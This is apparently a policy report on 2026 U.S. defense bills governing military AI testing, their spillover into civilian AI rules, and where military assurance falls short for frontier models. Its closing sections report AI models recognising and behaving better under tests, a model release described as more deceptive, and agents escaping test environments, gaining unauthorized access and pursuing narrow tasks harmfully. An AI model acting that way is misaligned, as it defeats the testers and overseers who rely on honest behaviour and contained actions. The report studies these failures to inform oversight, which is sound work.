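Gillibrand's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) also has a better way of deciding what to regulate. The secretary would designate certain uses as "high-consequence", such as intelligence support for lethal targeting, cyber operations and support for urgent military decisions. That category would cover the 40 planners' targeting tool, which falls below the 500-user threshold in the fiscal 2026 act, but not the expenses chatbot. Coons and Reed would apparently send both to the same under secretary.

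Senator Adam Schiff tried to broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive and the Coons-Reed bill cover weapons that can select *and* engage targets by themselves. Schiff's text in the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Under that wording, a munition that found tanks by itself and then waited for an operator to choose one would count as autonomous. So would many existing homing missiles, which could create so many routine reviews that the important ones get less attention.

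The Arms Control Association also found the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals. The committee may have accepted less specific language to keep Republican support, though the reason isn't clear from the record.

### The House version

The House Armed Services Committee took a lighter approach in its bill, which would have the Pentagon write or update policies and decide most of their content itself. The committee lists a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models as section 1512 and an update of policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems as section 1513.

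Section 1512 sets a goal of deploying models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth had already ordered this in a January memo, so the immediate effect would be small. But a later secretary, who could easily cancel the memo, would need Congress to change the statute.

Thirty days is enough for some tests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 questions, and software can ask a model that many overnight and compare the answers with a key. But summaries of intelligence reports usually need a human judge. Six analysts who each checked 20 summaries a day would need 25 working days to check 2,995, and 30 calendar days contain fewer working days than that. The testers would have to accept weaker evidence, hire more analysts or begin before the release, with the developer's cooperation. A 30-day goal would work much better if the contracts gave testers early access.

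The House's policy update would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover software for planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks.

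Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover most of this software, because a person still gives the final order. The House wording covers it explicitly. The Coons-Reed bill may cover it as an "artificial intelligence capability", unless the exception for systems that are not weapons excludes it. Combining the House's clearer scope with the Senate's more binding testing duties would be better than either alone.

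### Recording failures

Both committees proposed ways for the Pentagon to learn from problems with AI systems. The Senate committee's version includes a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which the Coons-Reed bill lacked. Section 1501 of the House bill covers the reporting of incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident is an event, such as a detector marking a bus as a tank, while a vulnerability is a weakness that an enemy could exploit, such as a paint pattern that hides a truck. Testers may find a vulnerability before it causes harm.

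These proposals could add more to assurance than another review would. Before fielding, the number of trials limits what testers can prove about rare failures. Once thousands of soldiers use a system, rare failures start to happen, and a shared record lets someone notice the pattern. Suppose three units in different countries each see a munition lock onto a harvester and abort the attack. Each unit might dismiss this as a fluke, but an engineer who saw all three reports would suspect the detector.

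To calculate a failure rate, however, the Pentagon would also need to record how often units use each system. Three mistakes in 300 attacks would be alarming, but three in 30,000 might be acceptable. Reporting also depends on people who may fear blame, so a unit that reports ten near misses may be more honest than one that reports none. Near misses are especially easy to hide because nobody was hurt.

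Vendors would be another useful source. Commercial models have far more civilian than military users, so a developer will often see a dangerous failure first. A repository that collected reports only from the military would miss many of these failures. The separate Banks-Gillibrand bill would require large AI contractors to report them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might also have been easier to resolve if vendors had had an agreed way to give evidence of unreliability to the people deciding on a use.

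### Supporters and critics

The best reason to support the Senate framework is that the present rules are easy to change, as President Trump's June order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 shows. A statute would keep the reviews in place whatever the new directive contained, so it matters less that the bill mostly repeats existing policy.

The new requirements for supervision and manual control would limit how much a commander could leave to the weapon, but the Pentagon would still decide how much supervision is enough. Small Wars Journal reported that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the president's order by blocking the elimination of human involvement in the "kill chain". That overstates the effect if it means a person must be involved in every attack, because the "appropriate levels" standard in the committee's text doesn't require that.

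The Senate committee approved the act by 18 votes to 9, and the House committee had approved its version by 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk. Kelly himself voted against the whole act in committee, citing its $1.15 trillion price, so the vote totals are weak evidence of what senators thought of the AI sections.

In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both versions as part of a wider effort by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disagreements about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. That may help explain why Republicans accepted a framework that Democrats had written. A senator who is happy with autonomous weapons might still object to the Pentagon setting and waiving its own rules for them.

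Others wanted more, including the Center for American Progress, whose *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. The bills by Gillibrand and Schiff show how such guardrails could be written into law. Their main advantage over the committee's text is that they also cover targeting support and weapons that only identify targets. But this broader coverage would require more reviews, and neither Michael's office nor DOT&E could do many more without extra staff.

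The legislation could affect industry beyond the two limits that Anthropic wanted. The Senate Armed Services Committee would make contractors justify any restrictions on technical data, a burden that now falls on the government. The committee presents this as a reform of weapons buying and repair. If it also applied to AI, testers would have a stronger claim to training records and model documentation, which they now usually have to negotiate for. Companies that sell mainly to civilians might refuse such terms, because their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. The Pentagon could still buy from companies that accepted, but it might not get the best model.

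Vendors would prefer a faster purchasing process, and the House's 30-day goal would favor companies that release new models often. But neither that goal nor the Coons-Reed bill would help a company under a supply-chain designation. The bill contains no rule on when the Pentagon may penalize a vendor for refusing to allow a particular use of its model. If another company decided in 2027 that its model was too unreliable for some mission, it would face the same choice that Anthropic did.

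### The December compromise

The Senate did not debate its framework on the floor before negotiators began work. On July 14 it voted 50 to 46 to move toward considering its bill, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the version passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft. Senators who preferred Gillibrand's or Schiff's wording therefore had not been able to amend the bill on the floor.

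The compromise that the House committee released on December 8 has several sections on testing in Title II, which covers research and development. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists these among them:

- Section 212 is on "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation" and the availability of annual reports.
- Section 217 is on a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs.
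- Section 218 is on an alternative testing pathway for certain programs.
- Section 226 is on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.
- Section 234 is a pilot program that uses automated tools to manage data security for AI systems.

The first two match earlier complaints about the loss of DOT&E's senior executives, test data and online annual reports. The repository would belong to the Test Resource Management Center, which is part of Michael's research and engineering office, so it is worth checking whether DOT&E's staff would have a guaranteed right to use the data. A heading gives only a section's subject, so a section on the "availability" of reports could require publication or only delivery to Congress.

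These headings do not show whether the compromise kept the Senate's framework for autonomous weapons, its incident repository, or House sections 1501, 1512 and 1513. The House sections were in Title XV, and the Coons-Reed bill would amend the part of the US Code on defense acquisition, so their successors could be in other titles and under other numbers. Their inclusion remains unconfirmed, but readers can check the joint explanatory statement.

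The final wording will matter as much as whether the provisions survive negotiations. Negotiators could keep the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but drop the part that makes DOT&E responsible for testing every covered system, which would put a familiar phrase into law and change very little. They could also keep the reviews but add a general waiver, which would let the Pentagon set them aside again.

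Both chambers still had to pass the compromise, and the president had to sign it. Until then, the Pentagon could revise Directive 3000.09 as it liked, provided it told the defense committees within 30 days.

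## How far have defense acts shaped civilian AI safety rules?

Whatever happens to the fiscal 2027 bill, Congress has already used defense acts to make AI law for people with no connection to the military. Kraus found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 took place in the annual defense bill. The documents support the claim about lawmaking well, but they contain little evidence that the military's way of testing AI has influenced civilian testing. Some show civilian practice influencing the military instead.

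The table grades each claimed influence. "Documented" means a law, policy or official publication names its source or adopts its text. "Plausible" means the wording, timing or contact between officials is consistent with influence, but no known document confirms it. "Unsupported" means no known document suggests influence, though it may still have occurred.

| Claimed influence | Grade |
|---|---|
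| The fiscal 2021 act led to NIST's AI risk framework | Documented |
| State laws and company policies use that framework | Documented |
| Definitions of AI from defense acts spread through federal rules | Documented |
| The fiscal 2023 act shaped civilian agencies' AI inventories and contracts | Documented |
| The fiscal 2023 act shaped civilian agencies' testing rules | Plausible |
| The Pentagon's AI principles influenced civilian ones | Plausible |
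| Pentagon testing vocabulary entered NIST's framework | Plausible |
| Pentagon testing influenced the federal center that tests frontier models | Plausible |
| Pentagon testing influenced developers' safety frameworks | Unsupported |
| Pentagon testing influenced the California and New York frontier laws | Unsupported |
| Civilian standards and industry practice shaped defense law | Documented |

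### A risk framework ordered in a defense act

The fiscal 2021 act contains an entire civilian law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the U.S. Code places in Division E. Congress used it to direct NIST to work with companies and other agencies on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The deadline was January 1, 2023, according to the U.S. Code (2021). NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks late, and noted in it that the act had directed the work. Federal News Network described the framework as non-binding and not specific to any industry.

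Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. Under the four functions of NIST's framework, the bank would decide who is responsible for the model ("govern"), identify whom its mistakes could hurt ("map"), test how often it rejects applicants who would have repaid ("measure"), and then fix, limit or withdraw it ("manage"). NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so if the bank found that the model rejected 8 percent of the applicants who would have repaid, it could decide to accept that rate.

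State laws have given NIST's voluntary framework some legal force, because following it can determine whether a company is liable. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, describes how legislatures point companies to NIST's framework or to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Under Texas's 2025 AI law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially follows NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI or another recognized framework. Colorado's 2024 law, which the legislature later postponed, required companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to run a risk management program, and made NIST's framework one of the standards for judging whether the program was reasonable.

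Companies also cite the framework. Microsoft organized its 2024 report on responsible AI around the four functions, and Google did much the same a year later. These reports show that the framework has spread, but they are weak evidence that products are safer, because a company can follow all four functions and still set itself easy targets.

It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without a defense act. The initiative act began as a separate House bill in March 2020, and House appropriators asked NIST for an AI risk framework that same year. NIST had already written frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy, which the AI version resembles, and it would probably have produced something similar without the act. But the fiscal 2021 defense act gave NIST a firm legal mandate two days before that Congress ended, when the separate bill would have lapsed.

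The framework's substance was civilian from the start. The U.S. Code directs NIST to support voluntary standards through "open, transparent, and consensus-based processes", whereas the Pentagon writes its test manuals differently.

Congress has not required even federal agencies to use the framework. A bill by Representative Ted Lieu, which FedScoop published in May 2026, would require them to. Another of Lieu's bills, dated April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests frontier models. That section starts by amending the definitions in the initiative act, so if the bill passed, Congress would be adding its law on frontier testing to a statute it first enacted as part of a defense act.

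### Two definitions of AI

A rule's definition of AI determines which systems an agency has to list, test or report. Federal rules rely mainly on two definitions, both from defense acts. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a study of how AI definitions spread, has a chapter on each act.

Besides ordering the Pentagon to define AI, Congress wrote its own five-part definition into section 238 of the fiscal 2019 act. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* sorts the parts into groups. Some describe what a system can do, such as learning without human oversight or thinking and acting like a person. Others describe how engineers build it, for example with machine learning. Under the shorter fiscal 2021 definition, AI is a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives"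 (U.S. Code, 2022).

The White House budget office used the 2019 definition in its 2024 guidance to agencies and again in its 2025 replacement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the 2021 definition, as did President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to AI. The two administrations therefore kept the same definitions, though they disagreed about most of AI policy. An August 2025 amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives, apparently meant for the fiscal 2026 bill, also takes one of its definitions from the fiscal 2023 defense act.

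The effect is easiest to see in what counts as AI. In its 2024 guidance, the budget office added that AI does not include systems that only follow rules written by people. Under that guidance, a benefits office would have AI to test if it used a trained model to flag suspicious claims, but not if it only compared each applicant's income with a fixed limit.

Both definitions seem to have civilian origins. The five-part version closely follows the FUTURE of AI Act, a December 2017 bill that would have set up an advisory committee in the Commerce Department. The text in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* shows that the shorter version is almost word for word the definition that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in May 2019. Congress put this civilian wording into law through the defense acts, and federal officials then copied it from there.

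The defense acts' definitions have had less influence on the states' frontier laws. California's 2025 law on frontier models follows the OECD's wording as revised in 2023. If its drafters had worked from the defense acts, they would probably have used the older OECD wording.

### Inventories, contracts and tests in civilian agencies

The fiscal 2023 act contains the Advancing American AI Act, whose two main requirements for civilian agencies were that they keep inventories of their AI uses for five years and that the White House budget office find a way to bring AI contracts into line with its guidance. The office carried out both. Its March 2024 memo cites the Advancing American AI Act as a legal basis, along with the AI in Government Act of 2020, passed as part of an appropriations law, and Biden's 2023 order. A second memo, in October 2024, dealt with contracts.

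The March memo went much further than the inventories. It gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to assess the likely impact of AI that affects people's rights or safety, test it in realistic conditions and set up monitoring. Agencies had to stop using any system that missed the deadline unless they had an extension or a waiver. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act has no such consequence for the Pentagon's models.

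The defense act deserves little credit for this rule. Biden ordered the minimum practices to be written, and Congress had asked for nothing so specific. The act required the budget office to consider earlier principles and the National Security Commission's advice, which may have helped, but the office could have done so without writing any testing rules.

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced both memos. It merged the categories of rights and safety into one, "high-impact AI", and kept the requirements for testing before use, impact assessments and monitoring. A future budget director could withdraw the testing rules with another memo. The inventories are better protected because Congress required them by statute, though only for five years.

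Although the duty to list AI uses began in a defense act, the budget office excused the Pentagon from listing its uses one by one. The public can therefore look up how the Department of Agriculture uses AI more easily than how the Army does.

### An emergency power and a limit on investors

Defense legislation came closest to regulating frontier developers directly almost by accident. In the fiscal 2019 act, Congress extended the Defense Production Act to September 2025. Biden's 2023 order used that Korean War law, which gives presidents power over industry, to require companies training very large models to tell the government about their training runs, their security and the results of their red-team tests. The requirement at first applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

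Nothing suggests that members of Congress had AI models in mind when they renewed the Defense Production Act in 2018, but without that renewal, Biden would have needed another legal basis for his executive order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule. California's frontier AI law uses the same threshold as the order, 10^26 operations.

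In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress also set limits for private investors. According to Kraus, the act's section on outbound investment gives the Treasury Department clear authority over American investment in sensitive technology in countries such as China. Treasury rules already ban, or require notice of, some investments in AI systems trained above certain computing thresholds. Congress authorized $150 million a year for two years to run the program. The investment rules are probably the most enforceable AI duties for private parties in the act, but they are meant to slow China's progress, and an investor can comply with them without knowing whether any model is safe.

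### Where developers' safety frameworks came from

If military testing had influenced frontier developers, the best place to find that influence would be their policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without more protection. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

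The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI came out in December 2024, too late to shape any of these developers' safety rules, and it excludes generative AI. The developers could have used older military guidance, but it was written for weapons and vehicles, and for a different purpose. Operational testers check whether a unit can do its job with a system, while the developers mostly assess what a malicious or uncontrolled model could do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and which safeguards it would then need.

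Anthropic said it based its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American biosafety levels, which require stricter containment in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. Both systems set precautions according to the hazard. In its 2024 update, Anthropic said it had also drawn on safety cases, the structured arguments that operators in high-risk industries make to show that a plant or vehicle is safe enough. The nuclear power and offshore oil industries and the British military used safety cases long before AI companies did.

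Other sources are just as clearly civilian. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, was modeled on aviation accident records. Much of developers' approach to protecting models comes from cybersecurity.

Some of these fields have military roots. Army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland worked out many of the methods of biological containment in the 1940s and 1950s, decades before civilian health agencies set out the four biosafety levels. "Red team" was a Cold War military term for the people who played the Soviet side in exercises. Google DeepMind's framework draws on security levels from a 2024 report by RAND, which began as an Air Force project. These connections are hard to count as effects of defense acts on AI, since most are much older than the first AI provision and none involves the Pentagon's tests of AI systems.

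### The California and New York laws

California's governor signed its frontier AI law on September 29, 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Basumallik and colleagues compare the flexible wording of section 1533 with the two state laws, but the comparison doesn't imply that either came from the other. California's law was also signed almost three months before the fiscal 2026 act became law, so it can't have copied the enacted section.

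California's legislators drew on a report by an expert group that the governor had convened. The group looked for lessons in the histories of the internet, tobacco and energy. The law's only obvious link to the military is that its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer does not have to plan for what the Pentagon might lawfully do with its model.

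The initiative act may influence civilian AI safety rules more than military testing does. California requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. NIST's framework is an obvious standard to use, so a document that Congress ordered in a defense act could affect how companies comply with state law.

New York's 72-hour deadline for AI developers to report incidents is weak evidence that the state borrowed from defense law. Pentagon contractors have had 72 hours to report cyber incidents for more than a decade, but European companies have the same deadline for reporting breaches of personal data, and Congress chose it in 2022 for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. New York's drafters could have taken the number from any of these rules or chosen it independently.

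### CAISI and the Pentagon

The evidence of military influence is somewhat stronger at CAISI, which the Commerce Department set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. In November 2024 the institute formed a task force on testing AI for national security risks. Its members included the CDAO and the National Security Agency, along with the Energy Department's laboratories and civilian health and cybersecurity agencies.

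Military officials therefore had a direct way to influence how civilians test frontier models. It is not known whether they used it to pass on any testing methods. The institute's first published tests, of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, examined biology, hacking and software skills with question sets, practical tasks and red-teaming. These methods would have been familiar to an AI company's own evaluators, and the tests did not much resemble an operational trial with troops and an adversary.

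This influence is plausible but not documented. Minutes from the task force, or a CAISI test plan that cited a Pentagon procedure as its source, would be enough to document it, though some of that material may be classified.

### An off switch that three documents share

The strongest evidence that civilian rules drew on anything military is shared wording. The Pentagon's 2020 principles include in "governable" the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. In December 2020, President Trump's executive order on AI in civilian agencies called for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI that performs inconsistently with its intended use. NIST's 2023 framework used the same phrase for much the same purpose.

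The order also names the Pentagon's principles as an example of what agencies had already adopted, and in the Advancing American AI Act, Congress told the budget office to consider the order's principles. These links form a fairly continuous path from a military principle to civilian guidance, but the path is not documented. Neither the president nor NIST said where the phrase came from, and an off switch is a common enough idea that two groups could independently describe it in similar words.

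The principles were partly civilian in origin, because the Pentagon based them on advice from the Defense Innovation Board, whose members came largely from technology companies and universities.

NIST's framework also often uses the abbreviation TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A Pentagon working group on autonomous systems had the same abbreviation in its name in 2015. This suggests that people who work on civilian and military AI read some of the same literature, but it doesn't show that they test in the same way. NIST's framework, for example, quotes an international standard on quality management to define "validation".

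### What defense law took from civilians

Civilian influence on defense law is much easier to document, because the defense provisions often name what they adopt. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, on contractors' AI security, draws on NIST's cybersecurity publications, and the Pentagon's certification program for contractors was already built on them. Section 1533 includes the government-wide program for approving cloud services. The risk guide from the Pentagon's CDAO draws on NIST's framework, which is civilian guidance that Congress had ordered in a defense act.

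Industry has also contributed methods. Software companies were paying outsiders to find flaws in the 1990s, and the Pentagon ran its first bug bounty in 2016. Congress extended the idea to foundation models in the fiscal 2024 act. Before Humane Intelligence ran the CDAO's exercise on medical chatbots, it helped organize a public red-teaming event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, where thousands of people tried to make commercial models produce unwanted output.

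Civilian politics has also entered defense law. A clause in section 6603 states that the section does not authorize intelligence officials to make a vendor alter a model to favor a viewpoint. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that this clause matches the language of Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

It makes sense that knowledge about testing frontier models passed from civilian companies to the military. Companies developed the models for civilian customers, found their worst failures first and wrote the early tests, while the military came in as a customer. Military testers would have had more to teach about the vehicle detector, which the Army commissioned.

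Defense purchasing could change this. If the Pentagon required strong protection of model weights under section 1513, a developer would probably protect them the same way for all its customers, so civilians would benefit too. The effect depends on contract terms that the Pentagon has not published.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

Congress rejected the proposal that could have had the defense bill's largest effect on civilian AI safety. It would have preempted state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override them. States have passed most of the binding American rules on AI developers, so a broad preemption clause could have removed those rules without replacing them.

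Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws first tried to pass it in the 2025 tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again in November, hoping to use the fiscal 2026 defense bill, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. A coalition of technology companies and the White House's AI chief backed the effort, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure.

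The compromise text came out five days later without the provision. MeriTalk attributed the outcome to strong resistance in both parties, and WilmerHale named Republican Senator Josh Hawley among the opponents. Negotiators also dropped a plan to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. A must-pass bill is a good way to pass provisions that few people mind, but its managers have a strong reason to leave out one with determined opponents, because including it could lose them votes for the rest of the bill.

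Trump then used an executive order. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* reported that he was preparing it when the bill's text came out, and he signed it on December 11. According to WilmerHale, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify laws to challenge. It also called for a national framework from Congress that would leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety. The order couldn't repeal state laws, so they stayed in force unless a court blocked them or a legislature repealed or weakened them.

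In 2026 the main proposals moved to separate bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill from members of both parties that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier companies in return. Preemption is easier to defend when it comes with federal duties like these, because companies would then have one set of rules in place of several, rather than no rules at all.

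The defense bill still attracted other civilian AI proposals. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had tried to use it to exempt AI from some antitrust law. Antitrust law can make it risky for rivals to agree to limit what they sell, so an exemption might let developers agree on a common safety standard or a slower pace. It might also allow agreements that benefit the companies but not the public. A short provision in a 4,110-page bill would be a poor way to decide which agreements to allow.

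It is unconfirmed whether the fiscal 2027 compromise contains preemption or the antitrust exemption. None of the nine division titles in the U.S. House of Representatives text of December 8 mentions AI or state law, but Division I, "Other Matters", could include either provision.

If the bill omits preemption, supporters will need Democratic help to add it to the next one, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state rules to outlast the midterm elections, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

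## Where do military assurance requirements fall short for frontier models?

The Pentagon wrote its testing rules for products like the Army's vehicle detector, which performs one task and has an owner who can demand changes. The rules fit frontier models much less well. Some of the gaps are technical, and neither developers nor outside evaluators have closed them yet. Others come from how Congress defined the Pentagon's duties, and Congress could close those in any annual defense authorization act.

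### A model with no fixed job

Testers can check a specification such as 90 percent recall in daylight, but nobody can write an equivalent specification for a model that one headquarters uses to summarize reports, translate messages, repair spreadsheets and draft an evacuation plan. A good score on translation is weak evidence that the model can draft a sound evacuation plan.

In open-ended work, a model may also have to decide what success means. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. On a research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. A tester with an answer key would struggle to score these choices, because the model's mistake was in what it aimed for.

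One solution is to test each use separately, as Congress intended when it told the Pentagon to set assessment levels by use. That works for an expenses chatbot, but it gets expensive across a large department. Suppose the Pentagon had 1,000 distinct uses and wanted 299 trials without a failure for each, enough to rule out a 1 percent failure rate. If people had to grade the answers, and each person graded 20 a day, the work would take about 60 people a year.

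It would take less work to add some requirements that apply to every use. For example, a model should stay within its permissions and report its actions accurately, whether it is handling travel claims or satellite images. Testers can write such requirements before they know the mission. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act specifies neither requirement.

### Results that expire

A test result applies to one version of a model, and developers now release new versions within weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

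A newer version can also behave worse. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, but *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two of OpenAI's safety evaluations. A buyer who had approved the predecessor and then accepted Astra without new tests would have ended up with a less trustworthy product.

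This is probably the easiest technical gap to close. The Pentagon could keep using the version it had tested until the next one passed the same tests, many of which software can rerun overnight. The drawback is using an older model for a while, which a headquarters that chooses targets should accept but may not be necessary for an office that writes newsletters. The 30-day deployment goal would make waiting harder.

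### Abilities that tests miss

Operational testers check whether a system is capable enough for its intended use. A vehicle detector, for example, fails if it finds too few trucks. Testers of a frontier model also have to check whether it has dangerous capabilities that a vehicle detector would not have, such as the ability to hack into banks.

For example, OpenAI judged in September that its Astra model, given suitable tools, could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the details. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this put the model above a threshold at which the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In an operational test of a hacking tool, the same ability would have counted as good performance.

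Establishing the upper limit of what a model can do is hard. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities with those tasks and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. It concluded that the model was roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

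Harder test tasks would help, but better models may soon solve those too. In the meantime, the Pentagon could limit the damage from an ability that testers missed by restricting what a model can access. A model that can read only one database and can't reach the internet has fewer ways to use hacking skills that nobody knew it had.

### Tests that a model recognizes

A model with "evaluation awareness" can recognize that it is being tested, and may behave better in the test than in real use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests.

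Test results are less informative when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of the Army's tests and behaves well in all of those. If it completes 299 trials without a failure, only about 30 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Thirty trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 10 percent, but the testers would think they had ruled out anything above 1 percent. They also wouldn't know which 30 trials provided that evidence.

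Military exercises may make the problem worse because they are often set in invented countries, which a model could take as a sign that it is being tested. But the military can also run trials with a real unit, real software and real past requests, which are probably harder to recognize as tests than a list of questions.

METR's confidence about Opus 4.6 came partly from weeks of public use without major incidents, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The Pentagon could wait for similar evidence before using a new model for anything dangerous, though civilian users rarely ask for help with military tasks such as planning an attack.

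### What the buyer can't see

The Pentagon usually has to negotiate for access to a commercial model's training data or weights, or to the developer's internal findings. Outside evaluators have the same problem. METR based its October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment risk solely on the company's internal risk report. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that later that month Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its systems.

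In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used extensive non-public data to examine the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A military buyer with only the public report would have had much less evidence for judging whether they had crossed it.

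The Pentagon would learn more from a developer's failed tests, incident records and results from unreleased versions than from the model's weights, which it may not need. A company also has less reason to refuse to share these records, because a thief couldn't use them to run the model.

Developers can also overlook their own problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and found three. It came across a fourth while gathering records to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A buyer who asks for the underlying records may therefore learn more than one who asks for a summary, and the request may help the developer find problems it missed.

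### Agents that work for days

An agent is a model that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or sending messages, until it finishes a task. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that agents in one benchmark can now recreate complex programs that would take people weeks.

Small risks add up over long tasks. If an agent takes 200 steps and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake at each one, it has an 18 percent chance of making at least one. In practice, agents catch some of their mistakes but may build on others. Long tasks also take much longer to check. If each review took two working days, reviewing 299 trials would take one expert more than two years.

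An agent can also deliver a working program after doing something unacceptable, such as reading files it had no permission to open. METR rates such incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and by how deceptive it was. A test that measures only mission success would miss both the overreach and the deception.

In several incidents in 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests left the intended test environment and acted on real systems. In one evaluation, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 acted beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). After a July incident, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes'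 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

The time and area limits that Directive 3000.09 sets for autonomous weapons are a useful precedent for software agents. An office could limit an agent to two hours and three databases, block outgoing messages, and require an operator's approval before it exceeds these limits. The directive doesn't cover such agents unless they are part of a weapon system.

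### Harm that is not a mistake

A model has misaligned goals if it consistently works toward something its users don't want. Unlike a detector that mistakes a bus for a tank, such a model can do harm while performing well, and it may hide what it did.

The difference affects whether agents fail separately or together. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing, about 10 will fail. If all 1,000 share a tendency to break rules when a deadline is close, they may all fail at the same time. Testers who never simulate a close deadline could see no failures.

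It can be hard to tell whether an incident was an accident or a sign of misalignment. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company later walked back that explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Fixing the configuration would have been enough only if it had been the sole cause.

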